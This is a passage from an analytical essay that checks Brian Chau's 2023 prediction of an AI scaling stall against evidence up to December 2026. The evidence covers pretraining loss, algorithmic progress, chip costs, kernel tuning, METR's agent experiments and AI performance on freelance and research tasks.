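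His main example concerns METR, an organization that tests AI models. For each model, METR estimates how long people take to do the software tasks that the model can complete half the time. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fitted an S-curve to METR's data that February and forecast a plateau in the near future. The S-curve matched the existing data far better than the other two curves in the comparison, but the first model released after the analysis exceeded the forecast. METR's chart still showed exponential growth at its last update in May, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), which also criticizes how METR computes its estimates.

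Someone who understands what drives a trend can forecast it better than a rule of thumb would, as when an engineer calculates a ramjet's top speed. For everyone else, Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten recommends Lindy's law, under which a trend will probably last about as long again as it already has. In the law's usual mathematical form, a trend that has lasted *t* years has a chance of *s* / (*t* + *s*) of ending within the next *s* years. Alexander dates the scaling era from 2019, so in 2026 the formula gives it a 22% chance of ending within two years.

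In 2023, scaling was four years old, so the same rule gives a 10 in 14 chance, or 71%, that it would end within ten years. By that standard, Chau's prediction of a stall was reasonable. The rule also gives a 17% chance that scaling would continue past 2043, and AGI could arrive before scaling ended, so a figure under 5% requires some further reason to think AGI is very far away. The results depend heavily on the starting date. If we count from 2010, when Alexander says modern deep learning began, the chance of a stall within ten years drops to 43%.

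Chau could also reply that he did look at what drives the trend, since he names as causes the one-time savings from specialized chips and hand-tuned kernels and the rising price of larger models. But Alexander asks people who make such claims whether they have calculated obvious things such as the growth of data centers and the speed of algorithmic progress, and part one contains neither calculation. Chau still held his view in January 2025, when he argued on a podcast that scaling had started to hit diminishing returns, according to the notes for Unsupervised Learning's *Brian Chau* (2025).

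Even if the predicted stall happens, it might not delay AGI much. In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Alexander argues that if language models stopped improving, laboratories would try alternatives they already had, and scaling would resume after a few months of confusion. The record for the fastest aircraft followed this pattern, with jets taking over as propellers reached their limits. Using Lindy's law, he estimates a 25% chance of another advance as large as the transformer within three years. He also considers an objection like Chau's, that the easy discoveries come first, and replies that growth in the number of researchers has usually made up for this.

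Chau's best answer here is the kernel curse, which could mean that laboratories need years to move their computing power to a new method. Alexander expects the move to be quick because the computing power already exists. Who is right depends on the new method, because one that still consists mostly of matrix multiplications could use the same chips almost immediately.

### The argument about regulation

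Chau finally concludes that overregulation "risks stomping out AI progress altogether", especially if governments restrict access to AI rather than its development. He writes that progress is "neither inevitable nor infinite". He brought this idea to politics through the Alliance for the Future, whose manifesto calls AI progress "far from a done deal" and opposes licensing schemes and new agencies. It proposes that governments punish harmful acts such as fraud, regardless of the technology used.

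The slowdown only partly supports this position. If AI stays close to its 2023 abilities, the catastrophes that worry AI safety researchers become less likely, and strict rules have less to prevent. But strict rules would also do less harm, because there would be little future progress to block. Chau mostly avoids this difficulty because he thought widespread use of the models that already existed would be an economic revolution even without further improvement, and restricting access would put that at risk.

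Evidence about chips and kernels doesn't settle whether regulation could stop AI altogether. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also took that possibility seriously, and gave regulation a 30% chance of derailing AGI before 2043. Their reason was nearly the opposite of Chau's. They expected governments to step in because AI would be advancing so fast that people feared for their jobs and safety.

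## How the claims fared from 2023 to December 2026

### Larger models disappoint

The first public test of Chau's forecast came in November 2024, when news reports suggested that larger models were disappointing the companies that trained them. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and a prominent advocate of scaling, told Reuters that results from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The Obsolete Newsletter, which collected the reports, noted that Sutskever's new company had much less money than its rivals and so stood to gain if people believed him. But OpenAI employees had told The Information something similar about Orion, the model that prompted Scott Sumner's essay on diminishing returns. They said it improved on its predecessors far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3 and might be no better at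 coding. Employees and researchers partly blamed a shortage of good data, a subject Chau had reserved for part three.

In January 2025, Chau said on Razib Khan's podcast, Unsupervised Learning, that scaling had started to hit diminishing returns. The podcast's notes also mention the expectation that AI will keep gaining power "purely through throwing more resources at the same problems", apparently as the view he was arguing against. His claim about scaling is narrower and easier to defend than his 2023 expectation that AI progress as a whole would stall within ten years. He and Khan then discussed recent advances by the Chinese company DeepSeek, so he evidently didn't think that all progress had ended.

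### Reasoning models

By then OpenAI had released o1, a model that writes out a long series of intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train it to do this. In the simplest version, the model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the steps that led to correct answers more likely. Developers could now spend compute on this second stage of training, or on letting the finished model work longer on each question. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, said that letting a poker program think for 20 seconds about a hand had helped as much as making it 100,000 times larger and training it 100,000 times longer.

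OpenAI's chart for o1 shows diminishing returns here too. It plots test scores on an ordinary scale against compute on a logarithmic one, so each further gain of the same size requires multiplying the compute. OpenAI also charged six times as much for an early version of o1 as for GPT-4o, its standard model at the time. According to the Obsolete Newsletter, it was increasingly likely that the first AI able to do advanced scientific research would cost more than the human researchers it replaced. Such a system would not meet the definition of AGI that Chau uses, which requires it to cost roughly the same as a human or less.

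Two years later, Anthropic's chief science officer published figures that show how much the new method had added. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, compared models by pretraining loss, which is their average error in predicting text they have not seen, and by a capability score that combines many benchmarks. A Chinese account of the post, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), gives these values for OpenAI's models:

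| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had called Orion, predicted text better than GPT-4o and scored ten points higher, so the larger training run did help. But o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o with almost the same loss, so nearly all of its improvement came after pretraining. Similarly, three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had the same loss, while their scores rose from 130 to 140.5. The figures don't include the loss OpenAI had expected from GPT-4.5, so they can't show whether its returns were worse than the scaling laws predicted or diminished only as much as predicted.

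Progress on benchmarks sped up in the same period. Epoch AI found that the best score on its capability index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterward. Ten points near the top of such a scale may not represent as much ability as ten near the bottom, but other measures also show acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared several possible curves by how well each predicted data left out of the fit, and found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures. METR's estimate of the length of task that AI can complete had been doubling about every seven months, but by early 2026 it was doubling every three or four, according to The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026). Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found it ironic that the faster trend had begun just when people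 were saying that pretraining had hit a wall.

An observation by the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2024) gives Chau some support. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread that has kept growing since 2024, the blogger notes that OpenAI and Anthropic each sped up only once. OpenAI's pace roughly doubled in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025, and both then advanced at a steady rate. Perhaps both speed-ups came from one new method, reinforcement learning, which Anthropic adopted on a large scale later than OpenAI did. A company can increase its spending on reinforcement learning very quickly while that spending is a small part of the training budget, but once it is a large part, it can grow only about as fast as the budget. Progress from the method would then follow an S-curve of the kind Chau described, although this one began after he had predicted that the older ones would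 flatten.

### Chips, electricity and kernels

Chips kept improving at about their old pace. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* cites an Epoch AI estimate that the computing a dollar buys grows by 30% a year, doubling about every 2.6 years. An EA Forum commenter had pointed Chau to a doubling time of 2.46 years for GPUs released up to 2021. The post applies its 30% rate to the whole period from 2019 to 2026, which could hide a recent slowdown, but it offers no sign of the break in the trend that Chau's argument depended on.

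Cheaper chips did not make computing plentiful. Todd suggested in 2026 that compute prices might be rising, as one would expect if algorithms were improving quickly relative to the supply of chips, because companies will pay more for a chip when better algorithms make it more useful. Rising prices would partly support Chau's prediction that the price of chips would become the main obstacle, but the cause would be rapid progress in algorithms, which he had left for part two.

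AI companies also had to start planning for their electricity needs. In 2024 Microsoft arranged to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island, the Pennsylvania nuclear plant. In 2025 xAI was building Colossus 2, a data center designed to use about a gigawatt.

Chau's claim about kernels has held up better. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* makes nearly the same argument about all tuning for particular hardware. The gains from this work have a limit, because a GPU can't be more than 100% busy and a number can't take up less than one bit. The post estimates the possible gain at perhaps twentyfold for a hasty first version of a program and threefold once engineers have spent some months on it. New chips and larger training runs create more tuning work, but the share of a chip's speed that engineers achieve stays about the same.

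The post also breaks down the six-hundredfold fall in the cost of matching GPT-2, from about $43,000 in 2019 to $73 seven years later. To check whether the overall picture is plausible, its writer guesses that hardware became 6 times cheaper, learning algorithms 5 times better, tuning 2.5 times better and data 8 times better. By these guesses, algorithms and data account for a factor of 40, and the chips and tuning that Chau covers in part one for a factor of 15, so he may have missed the larger gains by starting with hardware.

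The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small model (124 million parameters) to a fixed level of prediction error as fast as possible, provides actual measurements. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 people set 77 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to less than a minute and a half. Their methods included better training algorithms as well as faster kernels. The gain per record shrank after the first dozen or so, as Chau would expect, but then held steady. METR interviewed two frequent contestants, whose answers implied that each further 1% improvement took about 16 hours of work. To METR's surprise, that amount did not seem to have increased much over time.

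METR then gave the problem to AI agents, which tests a suggestion by one of Chau's commenters that programming assistants might take over kernel tuning. It started six runs from the March 2026 record of about 86 seconds and gave the agents continuous access to four servers of H100 GPUs. For each model, METR estimated the largest budget at which the agent achieved more than human contestants would have for the same money. These budgets ranged from zero to about $3,000. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. The newer GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real improvements, and METR thought about 70% of these were good enough for the contest to accept.

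Under the kernel curse, new model designs run slowly until somebody writes kernels for them. An agent that is worth its cost only for the first few thousand dollars can't yet solve this problem. But METR thought its setup was inefficient, and both companies have since released stronger models. The difference between the older and newer models also suggests that labor for writing kernels is becoming less scarce.

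### How much compute the leading models used

Chau expected the cost of larger training runs to hold AI back. In December 2026, Kaplan and his colleague Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year had each used less than 10^26 FLOP, and often much less. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) notes that this includes reinforcement learning. The smaller of the two training runs in the SemiAnalysis estimate, which was expected to cost about $300 million, would have needed 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. Models that advanced the frontier in 2026 thus used less compute than a run that Chau's source had considered affordable in January 2023.

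These figures also show that Chau was partly right. Training compute had once grown about a hundredfold from one GPT to the next. More than three years after GPT-4, a model trained with just under 10^26 FLOP used less than five times SemiAnalysis's estimate of GPT-4's compute. So growth in training compute did slow sharply for most of Anthropic's models, but Chau was wrong to think that AI progress would slow with it.

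The largest models may be exceptions. Vladimir Nesov replied to backslashN that a statement about "most" models does not rule out that Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's largest, used more compute. Nesov considered a figure of 3 × 10^26 FLOP for Fable 5, about 14 times GPT-4's compute. Anthropic has postponed the pretraining of its next large model to January 2027, and Nesov guessed that it would take 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP. That would be about 70 times GPT-4's compute but only an eighth of what SemiAnalysis calculated for a dense model with 10 trillion parameters.

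Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to algorithmic progress. The best outside estimate of its speed comes from Ho and colleagues, who calculated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) that algorithmic efficiency was improving about sixfold a year. They placed models tested on different benchmarks on a common scale and then, as Epoch AI explains, used data on training compute to separate the effect of more compute from that of better software. At sixfold a year, the compute needed for a given level of performance falls a hundredfold in a little over two and a half years. Even at 2023 chip prices, that would have cut the cost of the $30 billion training run in the SemiAnalysis estimate to $300 million by the second half of 2025.

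Such estimates may overstate algorithmic progress because some innovations help large models much more than small ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example in which using only part of a model for each token saves 10% at 10^20 FLOP but makes training four times as efficient at 10^25. A developer who adopted this method once and then only bought more chips would appear to be making algorithmic progress every year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* attributes to this effect much of the progress in an earlier Epoch AI estimate, which had compute requirements halving every eight months.

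This matters for Chau's argument because he treated hardware as a limit on everything else. If some algorithmic gains appear only as training runs grow, a chip shortage would slow those gains too. Davidson expects the distortion to be small for AI companies, which probably remeasure their progress every few months. But Kaplan calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because developers need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. A company can therefore train each model cheaply and still depend heavily on chips.

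### Pretraining recovers

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that pretraining loss was the best single guide to the pace of AI progress. The paper released the company's loss measurements for models going back to GPT-3.5, made on a fixed sample of OpenAI's code. Cotra and Denain (2026) analyzed the data for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They fitted two straight lines to the losses of the 13 models and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend give a factor between four and ten.

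The slow early period is the best published evidence for Chau's side. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and concludes that nearly all the company's progress in that time came from later stages of training. Sutskever's remark about a plateau was therefore a fair description of OpenAI's pretraining.

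But the plateau ended, and limits on hardware may not have caused it. The LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. The company's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as the result of two years of research coming together. On this account, OpenAI fixed its problems, then applied the knowledge and computing power it had built up in the meantime. Such a recovery would be temporary, and loss should soon fall more slowly again.

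Anthropic's figures fit that explanation fairly well. Its loss fell from 0.313 for the first Claude model in March 2023 to 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026, or about 0.02 a year. It then fell about twice as fast, reaching 0.225 for Anthropic's best unreleased model in November. Anthropic used different text from OpenAI, so the losses themselves can't be compared, but Anthropic's figures show no acceleration close to sevenfold.

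The way OpenAI measured loss could also explain part of its change in pace. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, suspects that the shape of the graph is an artifact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but reports that OpenAI admits its sample of code is small. He also mentions a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for the new way of splitting text into tokens that it introduced with GPT-4o. If the new tokens were longer and therefore harder to predict, the uncorrected figures would understate the progress made before 2026.

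Capabilities did not speed up to match, either. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), neither Epoch AI's capability index nor METR's own shows a break when OpenAI's loss began to fall faster. Three METR researchers suggested that models also differ in how well they use a long answer to work through a problem, and that this ability can improve while loss stays flat, or stay flat while loss improves. If they are right, pretraining and reasoning alternated as the main source of OpenAI's progress, which would explain how one could stall for almost three years without stalling the whole field.

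### AI at paid work

Chau advised economists to assume that AI would stay relatively close to what it could do in 2023. The Remote Labor Index tests this advice directly by giving AI agents real freelance projects that clients had paid for and counting how often the result is at least as good as the human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. An economist who had followed Chau's advice would have been badly wrong within four years, although Fable 5.2 still fell short of the professionals on most projects.

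In a less favorable study, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of its employees. No model met that standard on any task. Two Claude models did as well as a contractor at analyzing a data center, but on research tasks the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble identifying the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

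The study also gives reason for caution about the benchmark trends. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are roughly level on Epoch AI's capability index, but Astra averaged 65% on the company's own tasks, 17 points lower than Fable. Models with similar index scores can evidently differ considerably in usefulness, so a faster rise in the index may overstate how quickly AI is approaching the ability to do nearly all valuable work. However, Epoch AI's staff do unusual research, and its standard is higher than many paid workers elsewhere would ever have to meet.
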